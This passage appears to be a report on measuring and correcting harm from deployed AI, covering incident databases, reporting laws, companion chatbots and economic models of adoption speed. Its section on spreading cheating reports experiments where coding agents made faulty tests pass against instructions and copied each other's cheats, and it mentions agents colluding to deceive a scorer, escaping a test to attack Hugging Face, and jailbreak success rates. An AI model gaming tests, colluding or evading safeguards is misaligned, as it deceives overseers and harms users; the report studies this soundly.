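Measured rates may also be too low, because detectors miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. NIST still warns that its figures should be read as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

User reports give some idea of severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, only 6% of them about reward hacking. An AI model rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of cases and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. No one has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. The collection also cannot give a fault rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went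 well.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Multiplying exposure by a fault rate works only if one fault doesn't make the next more likely. Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that this can raise the rate dramatically. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions in advance.

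Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

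When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' programs, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Agents cheated partly because they took it to be permitted and partly because they learned how from others. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had no example to copy. Catching a cheat did not stop its spread, because the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 also cheated.

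Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was set up to cheat and 64 to stay honest, and no agent's work was labelled. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, doubling about every two rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents allowed only 20 actions per round may finish a round in minutes, so cheating could double several times before a person looks at the results.

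Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks announced that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the system had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

These findings may not apply in other settings. All the tasks were programming problems with one impossible test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. By the 3/n rule, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

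Agents have also cooperated to cheat outside such experiments. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped to attack Hugging Face. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A fault rate measured on single agents would have poorly predicted what the group did.

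### Harm that takes only one user

Some of the worst possible harms hardly depend on how widely people use a system. A terrorist who gets decisive help with a biological weapon needs only one model and perhaps a few conversations, whether the product has ten thousand users or a billion. More users may include more terrorists, but a determined attacker can seek out a product that few people use.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

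Someone who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that rarely fails. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological misuse succeeds 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a person would have an even chance of at least one success within about 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Success here means that the model gives an answer it should have refused, not that the attacker can make a weapon.

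A company that runs its model on its own servers can notice repeated attempts at misuse and block the account. In the 2026 Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper thinks companies can make such models very secure, though not perfectly so, if they combine the available safeguards. The interview is about a study he co-wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center on AI-enabled terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. He expects an attack on this scale to involve either a poorly protected model on a company's servers or an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

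With an open-weight model, the developer can't see the attempts or block the person making them. It can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

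## How long it takes to notice and correct harm

Correction time, which the exposure formula treats as a single number, has four parts: noticing the harm, attributing it to the AI system, deciding what to do and repairing the fault. These parts are slow for different reasons, so a measure that shortens one may not shorten the others.

### The four parts of the delay

People notice harm quickly when it is sudden and public. On 9 November 2026, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on the first day of a trial service. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service the same day. Scams can take longer to notice because victims don't know about each other, and some never realise that they are victims. In Taiwan, a romance-scam ring began setting up dating profiles in 2022, and prosecutors indicted 57 people only in September 2026. By then, the ring had allegedly used voice-changing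 software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Both cases are in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI.

*Attributing* the harm, or tracing it to the system, is hard when the harm has many possible causes, as illness does, or when a company doesn't know which model is inside a product it bought. In an IBM survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 54% admitted gaps in how they oversee their suppliers' AI, and only 21% monitored it continuously, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026).

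*Deciding* on a remedy is slow when it costs money or drives away customers, or when nobody knows whose decision it is. IBM asked the same executives who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

A developer can fix a model quickly when it runs on the developer's own servers, as GPT-4o did. Fixes are slow or incomplete when the software is on other people's computers, as with the CrowdStrike update and open-weight models.

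The parts don't have to come in this order. Toyooka stopped its buses before anyone knew why one had swerved into a wall. An operator who can switch a system off with little disruption can limit the harm first and look for the cause afterwards. This is harder once a hospital or bank depends on the system.

### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports meant to help people notice harm across many companies at once. It covers harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the database's editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1828.

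The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, gathers cases automatically from the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then separates *incidents*, in which AI contributed to actual harm, from *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 25 a day.

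Many of these entries don't describe harm that has happened. Of nine entries dated 2 December at the top of the list, six were hazards, including a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk to students by the Greek prime minister about faked videos. One of the three incidents was Anthropic's use of pirated books to train Claude, an old case back in the news. The total therefore rises when public figures warn about AI or journalists return to an old story.

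The AI Incident Database is more selective, but its count also depends on how its editors spend their time. Daniel Atherton's quarterly roundups for the database give the range of ID numbers assigned to new incidents: 1153 to 1253 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), 1254 to 1361 in the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and 1471 to 1618 in the one for May to July (Atherton, 2026). The other rows of this table come from the gaps between these ranges.

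| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 |

A rising count can mean that people use AI more, that they report more of what goes wrong, or that each use has become more dangerous. Reporting explains at least part of this rise. Atherton writes that the May to July batch included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo and cases the editors found by working through older coverage. The AI Incident Database also publishes a chart of its *reporting lag*, the time between an incident and the first published report of it (*Apps and Summaries*). Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years keep changing because late reports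 keep arriving. The most recent months will therefore usually look safer than they were.

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI use would help show whether incidents rose because AI became more dangerous or because people used it more, but the result depends on what counts as use. The number of new incidents rose by 47% from August–October 2025 to May–July 2026. Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI rose by about 25% between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Because that period is somewhat longer, incidents per user rose by at least 18%. But GitHub pull requests involving AI agents grew 28-fold between May 2025 and March 2026, so incidents per pull request of this kind fell by about 95%.

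Neither rate is reliable. Much of the database concerns fake videos and driverless cars, so pull requests are the wrong denominator. Dividing by users makes more sense, but the result depends heavily on how the incidents were found. If 40 of the 148 incidents came from the editors' searches through old reports, counting only the other 108 would show that incidents per user had fallen by about 14%. An incident rate is meaningful only if the incidents come from the kind of use that the denominator measures and people report them equally well in both periods.

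The larger problem is that both collections capture so little. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. At that level of use, the 148 incidents would be one for every 14 million person-months, far too few to be the true rate of harm. In another IBM survey, covered in IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026), organisations had an average of 54 incidents with AI agents in a year. If each of the 2,000 executives surveyed came from a different organisation, that is about 108,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database added 466 worldwide between August 2025 and July 2026. IBM counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct, so most of its incidents were probably minor, but even the 17% that executives called severe would come to about 18,000.

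The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence that AI is harming people less often, because the amount of AI news also grows when companies release products or share prices fall.

### Who has to report

Most harm never makes the news, so regulators in the EU and California have begun to require some developers to report it, though these requirements are narrow.

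In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

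The Act also requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, and requires organisations that use these systems to tell the provider when something goes wrong. But the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so in practice neither duty applies to anyone yet.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or inform an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would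 probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office will publish its first anonymous summary in 2027, so outsiders can't yet learn from the reports.

Both sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. They make it harder to hide harm, and they may help other companies notice a shared fault. But they would not have shortened the two months OpenAI took to detect what its agents were doing. They also don't help much with mistakes such as wrong medication lists, because a model's developer rarely hears about a patient who fell ill at home.

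### A slow correction: companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and some users talk to them for hours a day. Many users of Character.AI, one of the best-known services, were teenagers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens its chatbots to the public |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old user in Colorado dies by suicide |
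| February 2024 | A 14-year-old user in Florida dies by suicide |
| October 2024 | The Florida boy's mother sues, and the company announces new safety features |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the company introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of the Florida case go ahead, and New York passes a law on AI companions |
| September 2025 | The Colorado family sues, and the US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies |
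| October 2025 | California passes its own law, and Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | New York's law and Character.AI's restriction take effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and the company agrees to settle with the families |

A little over two years passed between the death in Colorado and the restriction on minors. Carrying out the restriction took 27 days of that time, from the announcement to the end of open-ended chats. It required no new research, since the company could have limited the service to adults from the start.

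People were slow to notice the harm because these conversations are private. Parents could see that a child was withdrawn or always on the phone, but teenagers withdraw for many other reasons. The company had the transcripts, so it could have searched them for signs of distress well before any family went to court.

It was even harder to establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths, because a suicide usually has several causes. The Colorado family sued nearly two years after their daughter's death, by which time other cases had become public. No court has ruled on this question because the families and the company settled before trial. The dates therefore show how long society took to act on a suspected harm.

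The longest delay that can be dated clearly is the full year between the first lawsuit and Character.AI's announcement that it would restrict under-18s. The company did make changes during that year, including warnings and parental controls, and a company may reasonably try a mild remedy before a drastic one. But minors kept using the product while it found out whether the mild remedies were enough. Even November 2025 may be too early to count the harm as corrected, because the restriction works only if the company can tell how old its users are, and teenagers can still turn to other chatbots.

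The two state laws address how harm is noticed. New York requires companion services to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California has a similar requirement, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many such referrals they made. That would give the state data that only the companies have now, though a rise in referrals could mean better detection rather than more distress.

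### A fast correction: the PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The flaws were in ordinary software, but the case shows that developers can correct problems quickly, and they may need to now that attackers also have AI.

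In this case, people noticed the problem before it was known to have harmed anyone. The cause was also easy to find, because an engineer can reproduce a software flaw and locate the faulty lines. The developers had little to decide, since they knew the code was theirs to fix and nobody wanted to keep the flaws.

Repair was the slow part, because the developers could publish a fix but couldn't install it on other people's servers. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness. Word of these flaws had even leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). They accepted a small, certain loss to avoid a larger one, much as Toyooka did with its buses.

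SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass attacks by then, which is encouraging, but a successful intruder may stay hidden for months.

This speed comes from decades of practice. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan credit the internet's defences to automated testing, better patching and *bug bounties*, which pay people to report flaws instead of exploiting them. They admit that in the painful early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Most AI harms have no comparable system. A parent who suspects that a chatbot is harming a child can't reproduce the relationship on a test machine or send the developer the faulty lines of code.

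### Checks that companies skip

Organisations that use AI could shorten every part of the delay by checking systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Surveys suggest that many do this badly, but nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell solutions to the problem.

In a September 2026 survey by Ernst & Young (EY), 47% of US AI leaders said their organisations had bypassed their own AI checks. EY also offers a service to strengthen clients' control over AI, advertised in *Know Your AI* (2023). The survey covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), so the margin of error is about seven percentage points even if the sample was random. The question also counts organisations that bypassed their checks only once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

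In the same survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents on their own systems, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. Of the companies that formally reviewed deployments, 92% found problems and changed their decisions as a result. EY sells such reviews, but if the figure is even roughly right, companies that skip them are missing faults they could have found before anyone was harmed.

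Surveys by other sellers had similar results. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) covers one by OneTrust, which makes governance software. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers one carried out by the research firm Vanson Bourne and presented by the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy. Schellman (2026), which audits and certifies companies, surveyed people who work with AI in US organisations. EY's December 2026 survey, done with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, is the largest of its three on the subject this year (EY, 2026).

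| Survey | What the organiser sells | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | Governance software | Not stated | Nearly half had AI take unapproved actions in the past year |
| Vanson Bourne, Avanade | IT consulting | 3,600 managers at large companies | 25% of those that deployed fast lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions |
| Schellman | Audits and certificates | 525 US professionals | 44% have procedures for responding to AI incidents |
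| IBM, June | AI and governance software | 2,000 technology executives | 17% of agent incidents were severe and took over four hours to contain |
| IBM, October | AI and governance software | Over 3,200 executives | 56% press ahead within agreed limits when governance lags behind |
| EY, December | Audits and AI advice | 1,754 senior leaders | 65% can halt an agent at once |

The sellers have a common interest, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Some of their headline figures are also less alarming than they sound. EY found that 99% of organisations had had an issue or near miss with an agent, but it didn't measure severity, and it counted wrong actions that the organisation blocked in time, as a working safeguard should. But executives have reasons to play down their own failures, and they can't report incidents they never noticed.

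Survey answers about specific abilities are more trustworthy than answers about confidence. In Schellman's survey, 74% of respondents thought their organisation could pass an AI audit, but only 27% called their governance programme fully mature. An organisation that can't halt an agent immediately will need some minimum time to correct harm, however good its monitoring is. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Among organisations whose agents had taken a wrong action, 77% of this group stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation.

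Companies skip checks partly because they want to be first. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders in the US technology industry in February 2026, and 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. The leaders also said that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

Slow checks can also delay the correction of harm. Amazon's cloud business interviewed 154 executives and found some organisations still using reviews designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026). The people who should notice a fault may then not know that the system exists. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts projects by risk before they start, asking for example whether they use personal data and whether a person must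 stay involved. That lets a company save its slowest checks for the uses that need them.

Organisations can improve oversight without using less AI. Schellman found agents in regular use at 78% of organisations with mature governance and 22% of those still developing theirs. IBM found that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than others and used far more agents than those that relied on manual governance. Good controls may let companies deploy with confidence, or well-run companies may be better at both oversight and deployment.

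### Why law arrives late

Fast-moving technology creates two problems for law. The first is the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on it, and it is hard to change. The second is the *pacing problem*: laws take years to pass while technology keeps moving. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to European AI law.

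Under the Collingridge dilemma, governments that legislate faster also legislate with less knowledge, so speed alone doesn't solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same trade-off as an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected.

The EU's AI Act illustrates both. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with detailed rules for high-risk uses but none specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The drafters had acted early and, as Collingridge would have predicted, had not foreseen how important general-purpose models would soon become. But lawmakers could still change the proposal. By December 2023 negotiators had agreed on rules for these models, which began to apply in August 2025.

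The high-risk rules have taken longer, although they were in the proposal from the beginning. They were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Ojanen and colleagues see the package as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. Both explanations may be true. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the law as amended in 2026 applies these rules from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

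By then, more than six and a half years will have passed between the proposal and the first high-risk obligations. The latest delay accounts for 16 months of that, long enough for the number of AI users worldwide to grow by a third at the recent rate of about 24% a year.

The pacing problem fits this history better than the Collingridge dilemma does. Legislators knew in 2021 that hiring software could discriminate, and they wrote rules against it. The delay came from turning those rules into standards that companies could follow and authorities could enforce. Ojanen and colleagues had found something similar in mid-2024, when they questioned 29 European AI experts in two rounds. The experts agreed that whether regulation stays useful would depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Hardly any of them came from industry, so the panel may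 have underrated the burden on companies.

Lawmakers can also act quickly when the problem is narrow. A California senator introduced the companion chatbot bill in January 2025, and it took effect less than a year later. By then the harm had been identified and the families had testified in public. Lawmakers who wait for evidence avoid the Collingridge dilemma, but in this case the evidence was the deaths of children.

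Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow policy in the United States on government rather than technology. They write that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the state's capacity to act. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than let the executive restrict AI through emergency powers, which they consider burdensome and easy to evade. This is a good reason to improve government, but it doesn't help with harms that occur before government improves.

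### What existing law already covers

A government can respond to harm from AI without an AI law. Companies are still liable for defective products, doctors for negligence, and advertisers for false claims, whether or not they use AI. The Florida lawsuit against Character.AI relied on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products, and it began a year before the first law on companion chatbots took effect. The Federal Trade Commission also used powers it already had, which let it act sooner than it could have under a new law.

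But these rules mostly put pressure on companies at the deciding stage, after someone has noticed the harm and traced it to a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, is meant to make harm easier to trace. The directive treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and allows judges to presume a defect when a case is too technical for the victim to prove.

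Liu argues that existing rules leave some necessary tasks undone, though he accepts that there is no "regulatory vacuum". He divides the delay in governing *embodied AI*, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, into three lags. The *observational lag* lasts until the authorities can reliably see where the machines are and how they affect people's work. The *institutional lag* runs from a confirmed signal to a substantive response. The *distributive lag* runs from measurable damage to wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

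Liu counts an institution as having responded only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, starts a funded programme or delivers support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. If we take the October 2024 lawsuit as the first confirmed signal about companion chatbots, the institutional lag in the United States was about seven months, measured to the passage of New York's law, or nearly thirteen, measured to the date that law took effect. Starting from the first death instead would add almost a year.

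He also warns that a short lag can be misleading if authorities see only a few of the deployments. For example, a regulator that reacts within a week to every incident it hears about is still slow overall if it hears about only one in a hundred.

The first two lags roughly match noticing, attributing and deciding. The third covers people who lose out even when the machines work as intended. In Liu's example, warehouse robots take over moving goods while people keep picking and packing them. Employment statistics still show the same workers in the same jobs, even if their hours or pay have fallen. Liu acknowledges that he has little direct evidence of this happening on a large scale, since general-purpose robots are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use. But many support programmes start only when someone formally loses a job, so a worker whose hours shrink a little each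 year might never qualify.

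## Economic models of how fast a risky technology should spread

People can take months or years to correct harm from AI. Economists who have modelled how fast a risky technology should spread find that this delay justifies a slower pace only under certain conditions. The best pace depends mainly on how people find out about the harm and whether they can then stop using the technology.

*Reversibility* is how fully and easily people can withdraw or repair a deployment after harm appears. A shop can switch off its chatbot in an afternoon, but a school system that has rebuilt its teaching around chatbots may be unable to go back. When people can't undo a step, waiting has an *option value* because they can learn more before deciding whether to take it.

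*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single company's decision about when to deploy AI. If the company deploys AI at once, it can't recover the cost of installing it. If it waits, it keeps its money but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. If it runs a pilot, it spends a limited amount and learns something while leaving the larger decision open. The choice is harder for a whole society, because much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision.

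### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that harms democracy. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage there will continue. Nobody knows in advance whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely, regardless of how many sectors use the technology.

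In the version behind their numerical example, a sector should switch once

N − O > p × s × [O / (r − g) + (D − 1) × N / (r − G)]

N is the sector's yearly output with the new technology, and O is its yearly output with the old one. The new technology improves at rate G and the old one at rate g. The chance that the disaster strikes this year is p, and s is the chance that the sector is then stuck. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of N, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a dollar next year than a dollar today.

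The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the loss it risks. If the sector gets stuck, it permanently gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage that exceeds what the new one produces. Dividing by r − G adds up the losses of all future years. For example, a loss of $1 a year that grows by 2.6% a year, discounted at 4%, is worth 1 / 0.014, or about $71, today.

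The best adoption path is gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. It is also typically *convex*, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up. As years pass without a disaster, p falls, and halving p roughly doubles the excess damage that is acceptable to risk in a sector.

For their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that use it would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula also gives the path in between:

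| Year | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | all | 58% |
| 60 | all | all |

There are two reasons society should adopt a better technology more slowly, odd as that seems. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. Second, when growth almost cancels out discounting, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present, so delaying the benefits by a few years matters little, while a permanent loss matters much more. At 3.8% growth, a permanent loss of $1 a year is equivalent to losing $500 today, compared with $71 when growth is slower.

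This result holds only if the growth rate is close to the discount rate and the damage grows with the technology. With a discount rate of 6% and everything else unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if the damage stays constant, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. The finding that adoption should be gradual is more robust, because it holds in all these variants.

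Without regulation, companies switch to a risky technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a company whose sector would suffer damage of four times its output counts only half of that damage. At 2.6% growth, about 92% of sectors would then have switched by year 30, instead of 29%. Companies may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a platform might be among the first to switch when it should be among the last. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where that is impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

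### Learning by doing

If people discover a harm only by using a technology, delaying its use also delays the discovery. Gans (2024) models this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a test but still change how people behave once millions of them react to each other.

The model has two periods. A regulator chooses the share of society, x, that gets access to an AI system in the first period. Full access brings a benefit b per period but also does damage d if the system is harmful, which has probability m. If the system is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is also x, so wider use teaches more. If use is reversible, the regulator withdraws a system known to be harmful. Leaving out discounting, the expected value when full release in the second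 period is worthwhile after no bad news is

V = x(b − md) + (1 − mx)(b − m′d)

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second is the chance that no bad news arrives, multiplied by the expected result of then releasing the system to everyone. Without bad news, the chance of harm falls to m′ = m(1 − x) / (1 − mx). If use is irreversible, another term, mx²(b − d), accounts for the people who cannot stop using a system that everyone knows is harmful.

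Suppose a system would bring society $160 million a year at full use, but has a one-in-four chance of being harmful, in which case full use also does $640 million of damage a year. The expected value of a year of full use is therefore zero (160 − 640/4 = 0). The table shows the expected value over two years. All of that value comes from what the regulator learns in the first year.

| Release in year one | Value if the system can be withdrawn | Value if it can't |
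|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| A quarter of society | $30 million | $22.5 million |
| Half | $60 million | $30 million |
| Everyone | $120 million | $0 |

If the system is released to half of society, in three cases out of four it is harmless and brings $160 million in year two, which adds $120 million to the average. In one case out of eight it is harmful but nobody notices, so everyone gets it in year two and society loses $480 million, which subtracts $60 million from the average. In the other one case out of eight, people notice the harm. If they can withdraw the system, society loses nothing in year two. If they can't, half of society is stuck with it and the loss is $240 million, which subtracts another $30 million.

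Wide release is therefore best when people can withdraw the system, and partial release when they can't. If use is reversible, full release is worthwhile even when the first year loses money on average, as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, describes this result as reversing the precautionary argument. If use is irreversible, learning by doing means that an optimist who would have released the system to everyone should hold back, and a pessimist who would have refused may do better to try it on a limited scale.

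With good monitoring, an even smaller release is better. If regulators monitored a tenth of society closely enough to detect a harmful system 80% of the time, an irreversible release to that tenth would be worth about $86 million. A release to half of society would be worth only $60 million, even if it were certain to reveal any harm. Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in his 2024 opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*.

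The case for wide release has two weak points. First, reversibility in this model means only that people can stop using the system, so harm already done may remain. In the unlucky case, full release still costs society $480 million in year one, and few people would accept that gamble if the damage were deaths. Second, the model assumes that use reveals harm and that the regulator acts on it before the next period. But millions of people used Zoom for months unable to see that its encryption was weaker than advertised, and Character.AI took a year after the first lawsuit to announce its restriction on minors.

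### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In both models, a well-meaning planner chooses the best pace. In practice, the developer usually decides first. It may know more about its system than any regulator, bear only part of the harm, and be too optimistic. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that under these conditions a tax on harm generally fails to produce the best outcome, because the regulator can't see how much harm the developer expects and so can't predict how it will respond to the tax. They propose letting the regulator require a test with a limited number of users before it decides whether to allow general release.

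*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In each period, a developer chooses the level of a technology, such as its number of users, and can never lower it afterward. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a higher level increases the benefit or harm. Both a higher level and the passage of time can reveal whether the technology is good or bad. Some side effects may appear only when many people have used it and enough time has passed.

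The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That path maximises

V₁ + βV₂ + β²V₃ + …, with level₁ ≤ level₂ ≤ level₃ …

where each V is the expected benefit to society in that period, given what the regulator knows by then, and β (between 0 and 1) discounts later periods. The regulator then makes this path a speed limit. The developer pays nothing for staying at or below it and may not exceed it. The limit is *adaptive*, because it changes as the regulator learns.

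The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst case is the outcome when the developer has the private information and preferences, among those the model allows, that make the rule perform worst.

Suppose the regulator would allow a million users this year and, barring bad news, three million next year. No rule can guarantee society more than this plan is worth, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Under a speed limit that matches the plan, society can expect at least that much. If the developer always goes up to the limit, it carries out the regulator's plan. If it stops at 600,000 users, it must have a reason, such as alarming test results or the hope of learning more before expanding. Because the developer gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, any reason strong enough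 to hold it back also makes stopping better for society.

A tax on each additional user lacks this protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies an earlier version of the problem, in which people learn about the technology only by using it. A developer may keep receiving news just good enough to continue, although a regulator with the same news would stop. Without a hard limit, the resulting loss to society can be arbitrarily large. This pattern is plausible for rare disasters, because each month without one makes the developer a little more confident until a disaster happens.

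The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule, which matters because a developer may ignore a limit it expects the regulator to abandon. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to a different rule would sometimes be better for society and never worse. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences.

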